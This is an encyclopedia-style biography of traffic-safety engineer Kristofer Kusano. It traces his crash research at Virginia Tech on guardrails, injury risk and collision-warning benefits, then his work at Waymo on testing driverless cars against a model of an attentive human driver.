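# Kristofer Kusano: from crash-safety research at Virginia Tech to Waymo

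## Training in crash research at Virginia Tech

Kristofer Kusano is an American traffic-safety engineer who studies how often, and how severely, driverless cars crash compared with cars that people drive. By October 2026 he was a senior staff researcher at Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, according to *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (Turnbull, 2026). He is the lead author of Waymo's main comparisons between its cars and human drivers. He was a graduate student at Virginia Tech, the state university in Blacksburg, Virginia, and then developed highway automation at Toyota before joining Waymo. In a profile for the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine (AAAM), Kusano described his main research area as "safety impact studies, both prospective and retrospective, of vehicle automation technologies".

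Kusano played saxophone and other woodwinds in high school and, as he told AAAM, almost studied music performance or education. He chose engineering instead, and as an undergraduate took a job in the laboratory of Clay Gabler, a crash researcher at Virginia Tech.

Kusano's first work at Virginia Tech was on guardrail impact tests. Highway agencies approve guardrails based on crash tests of new rail, but snowplows, mowers and low-speed collisions damage installed rail, and an agency with a limited budget has to decide which damage to repair. In *Pendulum Testing as a Means of Assessing the Crash Performance*, Gabauer, Kusano and colleagues (2010) sought experimental evidence to guide that decision. They swung a pendulum with roughly the mass of a pickup truck into two-post sections of steel guardrail at 17.5 or 20 mph. Three tests used undamaged rail and eleven used rail with one of five kinds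 of damage. A vertical tear was dangerous because it made the rail highly likely to rupture. A twisted blockout (the spacer between rail and post) did not affect the rail's strength. The pendulum struck the rail head-on, whereas a car that leaves the road usually hits it at an angle and slides along it, so the tests could compare the strength of damaged and undamaged rail but could not show whether a car would roll over or its occupants would be hurt.

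Before his senior year, Kusano joined a Toyota-funded project. He then stayed at Virginia Tech for a doctorate in mechanical engineering with Gabler as his advisor, although Gabler was a professor of biomedical engineering (UPI, 2012). During his doctoral work, Kusano was affiliated with the Virginia Tech-Wake Forest Center for Injury Biomechanics and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, which does road research.

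### Gabler's laboratory

Before he taught, Gabler worked at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, which he joined in 1984. There he worked on collisions between mismatched vehicles, on heads striking the pillars beside the windshield, and on event data recorders, according to Virginia Tech's *H. Clay Gabler III posthumously awarded the Kenneth A. Stonex Roadside Safety* (2022). He moved to Rowan University in 1998, the year he completed a doctorate at Princeton, and to Virginia Tech in 2005. He died in January 2021.

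Gabler's laboratory belonged to the Center for Injury Biomechanics, a partnership between Virginia Tech and Wake Forest University, and relied on crash modeling and simulation, according to Virginia Tech's obituary of him (2021). Its subjects ranged from guardrails and median barriers to motorcycle crashes and the performance of cars. Tom Hollowell, a former NHTSA research director, remembered Gabler for "unique approaches toward analyzing real world crash data", which Gabler used first to find a safety problem and then to suggest a test for it. Kusano's research has kept to the first half of that approach, starting with records of crashes on public roads.

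### Measuring the severity of a crash

Vehicle safety engineering has two broad aims. Crashworthiness is a vehicle's ability to protect the people inside it during a crash, through belts, airbags and a body that crumples in the right places. Crash avoidance aims to prevent the crash. NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), a report to Congress, credited engineers with "great strides" in crashworthiness but argued that a large further reduction in deaths, which stood at 41,059 in 2007, would have to come from preventing crashes. Kusano entered the field as its focus was shifting toward crash avoidance.

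A system that brakes a second before impact may not prevent the crash, but it may still spare the driver a broken leg. To measure that benefit, a researcher needs a measure of crash severity and a way to estimate injury from it.

The usual measure is delta-V, the change in a vehicle's velocity between the moment of impact and the moment of separation. If a car hits a rigid wall at 30 mph and stops dead, its delta-V is 30 mph. If the same car instead hits a parked car of equal weight and the two move off locked together, they travel at 15 mph and each has a delta-V of 15 mph. The striking car's speed is the same in both cases, but its occupants have a much milder crash in the second. Investigators can calculate delta-V from the depth and shape of the crushed metal. The vehicle figures in *The relationship between road traffic collision dynamics and traumatic brain injury pathology* came from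 this method.

Researchers grade each injury on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, from 1 (minor) to 6. A person's worst grade is their Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale score, or MAIS. MAIS2+ means a moderate injury or worse, and MAIS3+ means a serious injury or worse. Such injuries are uncommon even in the crashes that investigators study. Among belted front right passengers in frontal crashes, 5.1% had a MAIS2+ injury and 1.6% had a MAIS3+ injury, according to *Injury severity data for front and second row passengers in frontal crashes*.

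An injury risk function connects the two scales. It gives the probability of an injury at a chosen level from delta-V and some facts about the occupant. Researchers commonly fit it by logistic regression, which produces a formula such as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·ΔV + c·u))

where u is 1 for a person without a seat belt and 0 for a person with one, and the data determine a, b and c. Take, purely for illustration, a = −6, b = 0.15 per mph and c = 1.2. A belted driver then has an injury probability of about 18% at a delta-V of 30 mph and about 2% at 15 mph. Braking that halves the delta-V therefore removes most of the risk even though the crash still takes place. For an unbelted driver the same formula gives 43% and 7%.

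Kusano and Gabler (2010), in *Target Population for Injury Reduction from Pre-Crash Systems*, counted the people in the types of crash where a warning or braking system might intervene. Only 12% of them were unbelted, but this group suffered 45% of the serious injuries and 57% of the deaths. An estimate that ignored belt use would therefore misjudge which occupants a new system would help.

### What US crash records contain

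Most of Kusano's early work drew on the Crashworthiness Data System of the National Automotive Sampling System, or NASS/CDS. NHTSA's investigators at 24 sites around the country examined vehicles and crash scenes and recorded the occupants' injuries. Statistical weights scaled the sample up to national estimates. The data were detailed, but the sample was small. NHTSA (2011) told Congress that it struggled to reach 4,500 cases a year, compared with more than 5.5 million police-reported crashes and an estimated 16 million crashes in all.

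The database also left out whole classes of crash. It included a crash only if at least one passenger vehicle was damaged badly enough to need towing, so it contains few low-speed bumps. In 2011 NHTSA was still proposing to extend the system to other road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. The database has since ended, but the tow-away rule also applies to the Crash Investigation Sampling System, which NHTSA (2022) called its primary crash investigation study.

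Estimates of the share of crashes that are never reported to police vary widely. In a telephone survey for NHTSA, completed in 2010, people described 2,299 crashes, and the weighted answers implied that about 30% of crashes go unreported. The agency's totals of 5.5 million reported crashes and 16 million crashes overall imply about two thirds. Most unreported crashes involve only property damage, so underreporting affects a study of serious injuries less than a count of all collisions. It is a problem when comparing human drivers with a fleet of cars that records every contact, as Kusano later did at Waymo.

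An event data recorder is a device in a car that saves a few seconds of data around a crash, often including the car's speed and whether the driver was pressing the brake. The data can show what the driver did just before the crash as well as how hard the car hit, which the crushed metal also shows.

### How late drivers brake, and why

In *Method for Estimating Time to Collision at Braking*, Kusano and Gabler (2011) used these recorders to find out how late drivers brake before a rear-end crash. Designers of automatic braking need to know this because a system's benefit depends on what the driver would have done without it.

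They wanted to calculate time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. They searched NASS/CDS for the years 2000 to 2009 and selected crashes in which the vehicle ahead had stopped and investigators had recovered a recorder from the striking car. A stopped vehicle makes the calculation much easier because the closing speed is the striking car's own speed, and the gap at the moment of braking is the distance that car then traveled before impact, which they could calculate from its speed record.

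The search found 59 cases with complete records. In 12 of them, or 20%, the driver appeared not to have braked. In the other 47, drivers began to brake on average between 1.1 and 1.4 seconds before the collision. Where there was enough speed data to calculate their deceleration, it averaged 0.52 g, about half the acceleration of gravity.

A car going 40 mph is about 22 meters from a stopped vehicle when it has 1.25 seconds left before impact. Braking at 0.52 g, it needs about 31 meters to stop, so it hits at roughly 21 mph. At 0.8 g, which good tires can manage on dry asphalt, it would need about 20 meters and would just miss. Brake assist, which strengthens the driver's own braking, could therefore greatly help many drivers who brake late. It can't help the one in five who, on these figures, never braked.

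The sample was small and covered only cars whose recorders investigators could read, and not every automaker then sold the tools to read them. Drivers who braked in time to avoid a crash never entered the database, so the 1.1 to 1.4 seconds describe only drivers who crashed. Those are the right drivers for a designer of braking systems to study, but the figure is not an estimate of how people brake in general. SAE International, the engineering society that published the paper, gave Kusano's early research an Outstanding Paper Award.

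A recorder does not show why a driver reacted late, so Kusano and Gabler used NHTSA's crash causation survey in a 2012 analysis. The survey's researchers had arranged with local police and emergency services to reach crashes before anyone cleared the scene. They questioned drivers and witnesses while memories were fresh and checked the answers against the physical evidence. They assigned each crash a "critical reason", the last event in the causal chain, such as a driver's inattention, a failed tire or an icy road. The nationally representative part of the survey covers 5,471 crashes from July 2005 to December 2007.

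NHTSA reported that where researchers traced a crash to a driver, about 41% of the critical reasons were recognition errors, which include inattention, distraction and failing to look properly. About 34% were decision errors, such as driving too fast, and 10% were performance errors, such as overcorrecting. The large share of recognition errors suggests that a warning system could help, since a driver who is looking elsewhere may still have time to respond to an alarm. It is less clear that a warning would help a driver who is asleep or who has misjudged a gap while watching the road. The survey probably understates some of these other causes, because it covered only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight and missed the hours when tired and drunk drivers make up a larger share of traffic. It may also understate distraction, because it relied partly on what drivers were willing to admit at the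 roadside. The 41% covers every type of crash in the survey, so the share among rear-end crashes may differ.

### Forecasting and measuring safety

Researchers use findings of this kind in prospective studies, which estimate a safety system's effect before many cars have it. They simulate real crashes with the system on board and count the crashes and injuries the system would have prevented. A retrospective study measures what happened once the system was on the road. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, for example, compared data on cars' equipment with 12 million police-reported crashes from 13 states. According to MITRE's *Studies Find Automatic Braking Can Cut Crashes Over 40%*, cars with both forward collision warning and automatic braking struck the vehicle ahead 49% less often than cars with neither.

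The two methods can give quite different answers. A review, *Evidence for the Crash Avoidance Effectiveness of Intelligent and Connected Vehicle Technologies*, reported that automatic braking prevented 40% to 72% of relevant crashes in simulations and 27% to 46% in studies of actual crashes. According to the review, this is because simulations tend to assume ideal conditions, while results on the road also depend on how people drive and whether they use the system. But a manufacturer deciding whether to develop a system, or a regulator deciding whether to require one, often cannot wait for years of crash data. In his doctoral dissertation, *Methodology for Determining Crash and Injury Reduction from Emerging Crash Prevention Systems* (2013), Kusano tried to forecast the benefits of systems that warn of a collision ahead or brake to avoid it.

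## Estimating the benefits of collision warning and automatic braking

The dissertation extended a simulation that Kusano and Gabler had published a year earlier. In *Safety Benefits of Forward Collision Warning, Brake Assist, and Autonomous Braking Systems* (2012), they took real rear-end crashes and calculated how each would have ended if the striking car had been fitted with a pre-collision system, which uses a sensor to detect an imminent crash ahead and then warns the driver or applies the brakes. Toyota, which sold cars with these systems, had funded the project on which Kusano began this line of research.

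### Simulating 1,396 crashes

The sample consisted of 1,396 crashes that federal investigators had examined in detail. The records included photographs, scene diagrams and statements from drivers and police, according to ZME Science. With statistical weights, the sample represented 1.1 million crashes, an average of about 790 for each one simulated.

Kusano and Gabler tried three versions of the system on these crashes. The first sounded a warning when the time to collision fell to 1.7 seconds. The second added brake assist for drivers who responded to the warning by braking. The third also braked automatically at 0.6 g, starting 0.45 seconds before impact, even if the driver did nothing.

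The effect of a warning depends on the driver. Some people react faster than others, and some do not react at all, so Kusano and Gabler used probabilities for the driver's response instead of assuming one fixed reaction time. In outline, the expected number of injured drivers in a calculation of this kind is

N = Σᵢ wᵢ Σᵣ qᵣ · p(ΔVᵢᵣ)

where wᵢ is the statistical weight of crash i, qᵣ is the probability of driver response r, and p(ΔVᵢᵣ) is the injury risk at the delta-V that this response would produce. The benefit of the system is the percentage by which N falls when the system is on board.

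The warning alone prevented 3.2% of the crashes, and the full system prevented 7.7%. Delta-V fell by 14% to 34%. Among drivers who wore seat belts, the number with moderate to fatal injuries fell by 29% to 50%.

### Why injuries fell much more than crashes

Consider a car traveling at 20 m/s (45 mph) toward a stopped car. When 0.45 seconds remain, the gap is 9 meters. Automatic braking at 0.6 g, or about 5.9 m/s², then gives an impact speed of

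v = √(20² − 2 × 5.9 × 9) ≈ 17.1 m/s

The crash still happens, but the car hits with roughly 26% less kinetic energy. If the two cars weigh the same and move off together, each has a delta-V of about 8.6 m/s instead of 10 m/s. Under the illustrative injury formula in the previous section, a belted driver's risk falls from 6.6% to 4.2%, a drop of more than a third. Gabler gave a similar estimate for a car at this speed, according to ZME Science. He said the car would lose 10 to 12 km/h and the likelihood of serious injury would fall by about 35%.

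Preventing the crash is much harder. A car approaching a stopped car at speed v, with time to collision t, is a distance v·t away and needs a distance v²/2a to stop at a deceleration of a. It therefore stops in time only if v is no more than 2at. For 0.6 g and 0.45 seconds, that limit is 5.3 m/s, or about 12 mph. At higher speeds, automatic braking that starts this late can't prevent the crash by itself, though it makes the crash less severe.

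The warning also came late. In the 2011 recorder study, drivers who braked did so at an average time to collision of 1.1 to 1.4 seconds. A driver who hears an alarm at 1.7 seconds and takes a full second to respond doesn't start braking until 0.7 seconds. The alarm would mainly have helped people who were going to brake very late or not at all.

The 50% reduction in injuries applies only to belted drivers, but unbelted people account for a large share of the serious injuries and deaths in the crashes these systems address. Hard braking can also throw an unbelted driver out of position before the airbag inflates, so an injury formula based on ordinary crashes may not apply to them. On the other hand, a slower impact also protects the people in the car ahead. In rear-end crashes, they suffer half as many serious injuries as people in the striking car but twice as many deaths, according to Kusano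 and Gabler's 2010 count.

### The five parts of the dissertation

In *Methodology for Determining Crash and Injury Reduction from Emerging Crash Prevention Systems*, Kusano developed this calculation into a procedure that researchers could apply to any crash prevention system. It has five parts:

1. Identify the target population, meaning the crashes that the system could affect. Forward collision systems could apply to 31% of all US collisions, or 3.3 million a year, but to only 6% of serious-injury crashes and 7% of fatal crashes.
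2. Build and validate a model of the driver. For forward collision systems, the model describes how people brake after a warning.
3. Fit injury risk functions by logistic regression.
4. Model the reduction in severity by recalculating the delta-V of each crash with the system on board.
5. Add up the benefits as if every vehicle in the country had the system.

Even a forward collision system that never failed could prevent at most 7% of fatal crashes, because most fatal crashes are not the kind it is designed to address.

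Kusano simulated 2,459 rear-end crashes with different combinations of warning, brake assist and automatic braking. The systems prevented 3.4% to 7.2% of the crashes and reduced the number of drivers with MAIS2+ injuries by 32% to 55%. Kusano estimated that they would save $184 million to $338 million a year in economic costs. These results are close to those from 2012, so the earlier figures probably did not depend on a few heavily weighted crashes. However, the approach and the type of system were largely the same, so the results are not independent confirmation.

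### Warning systems already on sale

The 2012 simulation used one generic system, but the systems automakers sold differed widely. NHTSA had begun testing collision and lane departure warnings in its New Car Assessment Program, which also produces the star ratings for crash protection. Kusano, Gabler and Gorman used the test-track results to model 16 collision warning systems and 10 lane departure warning systems in *Fleetwide Safety Benefits of Production Forward Collision and Lane Departure Warning Systems* (2014).

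The least effective of the 16 collision warning systems would prevent 9% of rear-end crashes if every US vehicle had it, and the most effective would prevent 53%. The systems would reduce the number of drivers with MAIS2+ injuries by 19% to 60%. Much of the difference came from how early each system gave its warning. A driver who takes one second to respond and then brakes at 0.52 g, the average in the recorder study, can avoid a stopped car at speeds up to about 16 mph if the warning comes 1.7 seconds before the projected collision. With a warning at 2.7 seconds, the limit is about 39 mph.

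A system's minimum operating speed also had a large effect. Kusano and colleagues recommended that future tests include warnings below 25 mph, because a system that doesn't warn drivers in slow traffic misses crashes it could have prevented.

Earlier warnings can annoy drivers, which these percentages do not take into account. If an alarm sounds when a driver was about to brake anyway, the driver may learn to ignore it or switch it off. To set the timing well, designers need to know when people brake in ordinary traffic, which crash records don't show. After the doctorate, Kusano stayed in Gabler's group as a postdoctoral researcher and worked with naturalistic driving data, which come from instrumented cars that people use for everyday trips. Part of this work was a method for finding the stretches in which one car follows another.

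For a related dissertation, *Driver Behavior in Car Following*, Rong Chen, who published with Kusano, used recordings from Virginia Tech's 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study. Chen analyzed more than 43,000 trips and 1.1 million miles by over 100 drivers, and measured the time to collision at which they braked or changed lanes at different speeds. Designers can use these measurements to delay a warning until most drivers would already have acted. The data also include successful braking, which the recorder study lacked.

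### Lane departure

The forecast for lane departure warning depended on what triggered the warning. Kusano and colleagues estimated that all ten systems would prevent 29% to 32% of the relevant crashes if they reacted to the distance between the car and the lane marking. The range widened to 13% to 47% if the systems reacted to the time left before the car crossed the marking. A car that veers sharply reaches the marking much sooner than one that drifts toward it, so systems that perform alike in a test based on distance can still warn at very different times. Kusano and colleagues suggested that the official tests consider both measures.

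A system can also steer the car back toward its lane. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2015) compared this with a warning in *Potential Safety Benefits of Lane Departure Warning and Prevention Systems*, a study for Toyota's Collaborative Safety Research Center. In its 2017 summary of the study, the US Department of Transportation reported that steering assistance could cut lane departure crashes by 51%. Steering has an advantage over a warning because it does not have to wait for the driver to react.

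Scanlon, Kusano and Gabler (2015), in *The Influence of Roadway Characteristics on Potential Safety Benefits*, estimated that on roads without a shoulder, where there is no room to recover, a warning would prevent no crashes and automatic steering would prevent 1%. Of the crashes they studied, 29% happened on such roads.

### Results from real traffic

In 2016, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, published *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes*, the first US results based on police-reported crashes. Cars with a warning alone had 23% fewer rear-end crashes in which they struck another vehicle, and cars that also had automatic braking had 39% fewer. IIHS then added data from another automaker and another year of crashes from some states. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*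 (Cicchino, 2017) reported final reductions of 27% with a warning alone and 50% with automatic braking as well. For crashes with injuries, the reductions were 20% and 56%.

Cicchino used crash rates per insured vehicle in 22 states to compare cars with the optional systems to cars of the same models without them. This removes many differences between car models, but buyers who pay for safety equipment may drive differently from those who do not. Cicchino controlled for driver characteristics and for where owners kept their cars. Most of the cars with these systems also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead and may account for some of the measured benefit.

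The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) found a similar benefit in newer cars when it extended its comparison to model years 2015 to 2023 in *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). Cars with automatic braking, all of which also had a collision warning, struck the vehicle ahead 49.1% less often. The reduction was 45.5% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 51.6% for model years 2021 to 2023.

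PARTS did not know how far each car had traveled, so it used crashes in which a car was hit from behind as a stand-in for exposure to traffic. In simplified form, the calculation is

reduction = 1 − (Sₑ / Cₑ) / (Sᵤ / Cᵤ)

where S counts crashes in which the car struck the vehicle ahead, C counts crashes in which it was struck from behind, and the subscripts stand for equipped and unequipped cars. The method assumes that automatic braking does not change how often a car is struck. Cicchino found that it might: cars with both warning and automatic braking were struck from behind 20% more often. If the same were true of the cars in the PARTS data, the actual reduction would be about 39% instead of 49%. PARTS cites comparisons based on miles traveled in support of its method, and Cicchino's own 50% did not rely on this assumption, so a reduction of around half still looks reasonable.

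### Why the simulation predicted so little prevention

In 2012, Kusano and Gabler greatly underestimated how many rear-end crashes collision warning and automatic braking would prevent, even though simulations tend to overestimate prevention.

One reason is that the sample contained only tow-away crashes, while police reports also cover many milder crashes, which are easier to prevent. Cicchino found that a Volvo system that braked only at speeds up to 19 mph and gave no warning still reduced police-reported rear-end crashes by 43%. Insurance claims for Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023 fit the same pattern. According to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), crash avoidance systems mainly eliminate crashes at slower speeds, which is one reason the average cost of the remaining claims rises.

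The assumed system mattered at least as much. *Prospects for the Collision-Free Car*, Gorman's 2013 Virginia Tech thesis, simulated 977 tow-away crashes into stationary vehicles, using models of five systems from 2011 cars. The system modeled on Volvo's prevented 79% to 92% of the crashes, while the one modeled on BMW's prevented 11% to 14%. All the crashes came from the same tow-away database that Kusano used, so the sample alone cannot explain a figure as low as 7.7%. The system in the 2012 study acted too late to stop most cars. Automakers have since improved braking at higher speeds. *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (IIHS, 2025) reports that 22 of the 30 latest vehicles earned a good or acceptable rating in a test that requires systems to prevent or greatly soften such crashes.

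The studies also counted different outcomes. The simulation counted a crash as prevented only if the cars never touched. Police data leave out crashes that braking reduces to bumps nobody reports. Similarly, injury counts leave out crashes that still happen but hurt no one, and PARTS could not separate these from crashes that never occurred.

This makes the injury forecast hard to check. The predicted 50% reduction in injured belted drivers resembles the 55.3% reduction that PARTS found for crashes with moderate or worse injuries. But PARTS counted crashes instead of drivers, included unbelted people, and relied on police officers' judgments of injury. Nearly 90% of those crashes involved only a suspected minor injury on the police scale. The reduction was smaller for fatal or serious-injury crashes, at 41.8%, perhaps because many of them involve very high speeds or impaired drivers. The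 field data support a large reduction in injuries, but they do not confirm the 50% figure.

For collision warning alone, Cicchino measured a 27% reduction, which falls within the 2014 forecast of 9% to 53%, but that range is so wide that the match is weak evidence of the forecast's accuracy. The lane departure forecast was much less accurate. PARTS found that cars with only a lane departure warning had about 2% fewer single-vehicle road-departure crashes, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5% to 4.7%, so the warning may have had no effect. Adding a system that steers the car back into its lane raised the reduction to 5.3%.

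Toyota's funding does not easily explain these errors. The company had a commercial interest in favorable forecasts, but the group underestimated automatic braking and overestimated lane departure warning. Part of the lane departure gap arises because the simulations covered cars that drifted out of their lanes, while PARTS counted a broader group of road departures. Drivers' habits probably account for much of the rest. PARTS had data on which systems each car was built with but not on whether they were on at the time of the crash, and it cites earlier research showing that drivers use lane-keeping systems less than the other features it examined.

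## From Toyota to Waymo's safety research team

After postdoctoral work at Virginia Tech, Kusano joined Toyota, and told AAAM that the job was "developing highway automation systems". Public biographies include little else about the job and no date for the later move to Waymo. The Toyota years probably fall mostly between about 2015 and 2021, because Kusano was a student member of AAAM from about 2010 to 2015 and has been a professional member since 2021.

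The first Waymo study known to have Kusano as an author dates from 2021. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, a November 2020 safety report by Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, has five authors, and Kusano is not one of them. This fits a move to Waymo around that time, but it is weak evidence because many Waymo researchers would have been missing from so short a list.

John Scanlon, who had studied lane departure with Kusano and Gabler at Virginia Tech, led the 2021 study. The team reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated how Waymo's software would have driven in them. Kusano's doctoral simulations had used the same method, but they added a warning or braking system to the car instead of replacing the driver entirely.

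Scanlon has the clearest tie to Gabler's laboratory among Kusano's regular co-authors at Waymo. Trent Victor, the director of safety research and best practices, came from Volvo's safety center and had been an adjunct professor of driver behavior at Chalmers and the University of Iowa, according to AutoSens' *Dr Trent Victor*. Johan Engström, another frequent co-author, led Waymo's work on how quickly drivers respond to surprising events.

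### Testing against an attentive driver

A collision warning leaves a person in charge of the car, whereas an automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task. At level 4 on SAE International's scale, an ADS does not need a human to take over within its permitted area and conditions. Before removing the human driver, Waymo had to judge how its system would handle emergencies that test cars rarely encounter.

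*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the methods Waymo used. It tests whether the system avoids collisions at least as well as a sober, attentive human when another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light. Waymo calls its model of this human NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict".

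Kusano's doctoral work used a driver model to predict how people would respond to an alarm, so the model was part of the system under study. Waymo instead uses the driver model as the standard that its driving system has to match.

NIEON has two parts. One sets the moment of response, using data on human drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. In simplified form,

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

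where the ramp-up time runs from the start of the surprising event to the point at which the event has fully developed. The model therefore responds faster to a pedestrian who darts out than to a car that drifts slowly across a lane line. The other part, which Kusano helped to develop, simulates the escape. It tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever gives the best result. A real driver has to choose one without knowing how the others would have ended.

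The choice of a matters a great deal. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 meters ahead of a car going 30 mph, and the driver can brake at 0.8 g. The car stops about half a meter short of the pedestrian if the driver responds in 0.6 seconds, but hits the pedestrian at about 13 mph if the response takes 0.8 seconds. Waymo uses a smaller a for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than with vehicles, which makes the standard stricter where a collision is more likely to hurt someone.

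No human drives like NIEON all the time, because everyone looks away from the road now and then. To support its use as a benchmark, Kusano and colleagues cited a result from a second study of reconstructed fatal crashes, which SAE International issued in 2026 as *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. When placed in the position of the road user who had to respond to someone else's surprising action, NIEON removed 84% of the serious-injury risk. Because the study included only fatal crashes, it left out drivers who had responded well enough to prevent a death. The 84% figure shows that the model outperforms the drivers in those crashes, but it is weaker evidence of how the model compares with drivers in general.

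### More than 13,000 scenarios

Waymo assembled more than 13,000 scenarios for the start of driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Pedestrians or cyclists appeared in 48% of them and other vehicles in the rest. Many began as staged encounters on a test track. Engineers recorded what the car's sensors detected, then changed the speeds or positions of the other road users in simulation to make a collision more likely. They created the most dangerous scenes entirely by computer.

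Waymo already had scenarios from its service in suburban Chandler, but its cars met eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas. Groups of more than 20 people were about 50 times as common in San Francisco. The team added scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks away from a crowd or jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

Scenarios that NIEON always passes or always fails cannot separate a good system from a poor one. The team therefore ran NIEON with several response times and, for each group of similar scenarios, tested whether its failure rate changed by a statistically significant amount. If it did not, they added scenarios to that group.

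To pass, the ADS had to match or beat NIEON on both collisions and likely serious injuries, for vehicles as a whole, for pedestrians and cyclists as a whole, and within each of 35 narrower groups. This prevents good results with cars from masking poor results with cyclists. Kusano and colleagues reported that the system passed but did not publish its scores, so readers cannot tell by how much.

The test also leaves out sensor failures and conflicts that the ADS starts, which Waymo examines by other methods. Nor does it cover what may happen after the ADS avoids a collision, such as being hit from behind after braking hard. That omission could matter because Cicchino found that cars with automatic braking were struck from behind more often.

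Unlike the crashes in Kusano's dissertation, these scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur on the road, so the results can't predict a crash rate. They show whether the system can handle the situations in the collection. The team reviewed 419 simulated collisions from road tests, each showing what might have happened if the test driver had not taken over. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of them, or 25%. Nearly half of those 106 involved vehicles pulling out of parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo added scenarios to fill the gaps, but it could do so only for the kinds of conflict its test cars had already met.

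The checks on the simulator were more reassuring. About ten runs of the same software gave nearly identical results. Before each new driverless service, the team also repeated about 70 scenarios on a track with soft dummies and required the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the real car did. The track tests covered pedestrians and cyclists but not high-speed crashes between vehicles, which would be too dangerous to stage. The larger weakness is that Waymo chose the scenarios, set NIEON's response time and ran the simulations, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

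### Estimating injuries in simulated crashes

Waymo needed to estimate how badly each simulated collision might hurt people. As in Kusano's doctoral work, the output of an impact model goes into an injury risk function. For collisions between vehicles, the function accounts for impacts from any direction, which the doctoral work had little need to do because it studied rear-end crashes. For pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the function uses impact speed. The calculation covers everyone involved, while the main figures in the doctoral work counted only drivers.

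Kusano's dissertation added up injury probabilities to forecast how many drivers would be injured. Collision avoidance testing instead counts a "serious injury event" whenever the probability of a MAIS3+ injury reaches a threshold. The threshold is 5% for collisions between vehicles and 10% for most pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. It is 1.5% for child pedestrians because the risk curves did not account for age and a child is more likely to come into contact with the lower part of the vehicle.

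A threshold makes it easy to compare two systems scenario by scenario, but it discards information. Ten vehicle collisions with a 4% risk each would produce 0.4 serious injuries on average but count as no serious injury events, while a single collision with a 6% risk would count as one. The separate count of all collisions partly makes up for this, because it would be ten in the first case and one in the second.

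Moderate and minor injuries have no separate measure. Kusano and colleagues explained that risk curves usually come from investigations of past crashes, which provide less and poorer data on these injuries. They expected this gap to matter more if automated driving makes serious injuries rare.

### The later Reference Driver

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) presented a successor to NIEON called Reference Driver, or ReD, which it developed with TU Delft, a Dutch technical university. NIEON mainly estimates when a person would react. ReD also simulates how a careful driver keeps revising a guess about what others will do and then chooses to brake, swerve or do both. It can also represent a driver who slows down early and avoids the conflict. Waymo released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can examine ReD more closely than the 2022 tests.

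Waymo did not name Kusano in its announcement, and it is unclear whether Kusano had any part in ReD. Kusano's documented connection is to NIEON, whose general approach ReD extends.

### A common way to sort conflicts

Kusano's doctoral procedure began by identifying the crashes that a system could affect. For a collision warning, rear-end crashes were a workable category. An ADS can be involved in any kind of crash, and its developers also want to learn from near misses, so they need a much broader classification. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues proposed one in *Framework for a Conflict Typology including Contributing Factors* (2023), which they presented at a vehicle safety conference in Yokohama that April.

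They described each conflict in five layers. The first two record who or what was involved and the general layout, such as two vehicles crossing at an intersection. The third gives each party's maneuver, and the fourth identifies the initiator, whose surprising action began the conflict, and the responder. The fifth lists contributing factors, such as distraction. Every conflict has exactly two parties, although one may be a tree or the ground, so they treated a pileup as a series of separate conflicts.

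The initiator is not necessarily at fault. If a driver brakes suddenly for a child and a tailgater hits the car, the driver who braked is the initiator, but the tailgater would usually be legally at fault. Kusano and colleagues defined surprise by what an outside observer would expect in that traffic, so the label does not depend on what either driver felt or later told the police.

They tried the scheme on a national crash database and a small set of recordings from everyday driving, and reported that it could describe events in both. It was weakest on contributing factors. Crash databases contain many severe crashes but record little about what the driver was doing. Video from instrumented cars shows the driver, but mostly in near misses and mild crashes. If distraction is more common in the video data, that may be because distraction causes mild conflicts more often than severe crashes,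 or because crash investigators fail to detect it.

An ADS adds another difficulty. It may react as late as a distracted driver, but because it failed to recognize an object rather than because it was looking at a phone. The 2023 paper left the application to ADS conflicts for later.

### What counts as good driving

In the interview with AAAM, Kusano called the lack of objective measures of "good driving behavior" a "critical gap" in the evaluation of automated vehicles, and suggested that research on human behavior could help fill it. This problem had already come up in the 2022 tests. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new software version had more simulated contacts than the old one. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo's reviewers judged the new behavior more cautious and, since it still met the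 standard, made no change. They may have been right, but they had to rely on judgment because the collision count favored the old version.

Kusano was "encouraged" by vehicle automation's potential to improve road safety but said it was "not a panacea". It might greatly change transportation within Kusano's lifetime, and cars without a driver's seat would raise new questions about how to protect occupants. Kusano was speaking as a Waymo employee, but these views are more guarded than much of what companies say about their own products.

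Baccelli (2026) posted the interview, *AAAM Member Spotlight*, in April 2026, but it probably dates from 2025. Kusano mentioned plans for AAAM's meeting in Indianapolis that fall, and AAAM met there in October 2025 (Baccelli, *AAAM's 69th Annual Scientific Conference Boasts Exciting New Offerings*, 2025). It also met there in 2023, but its website lists the interview next to posts from September 2025.

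### One million miles without a driver

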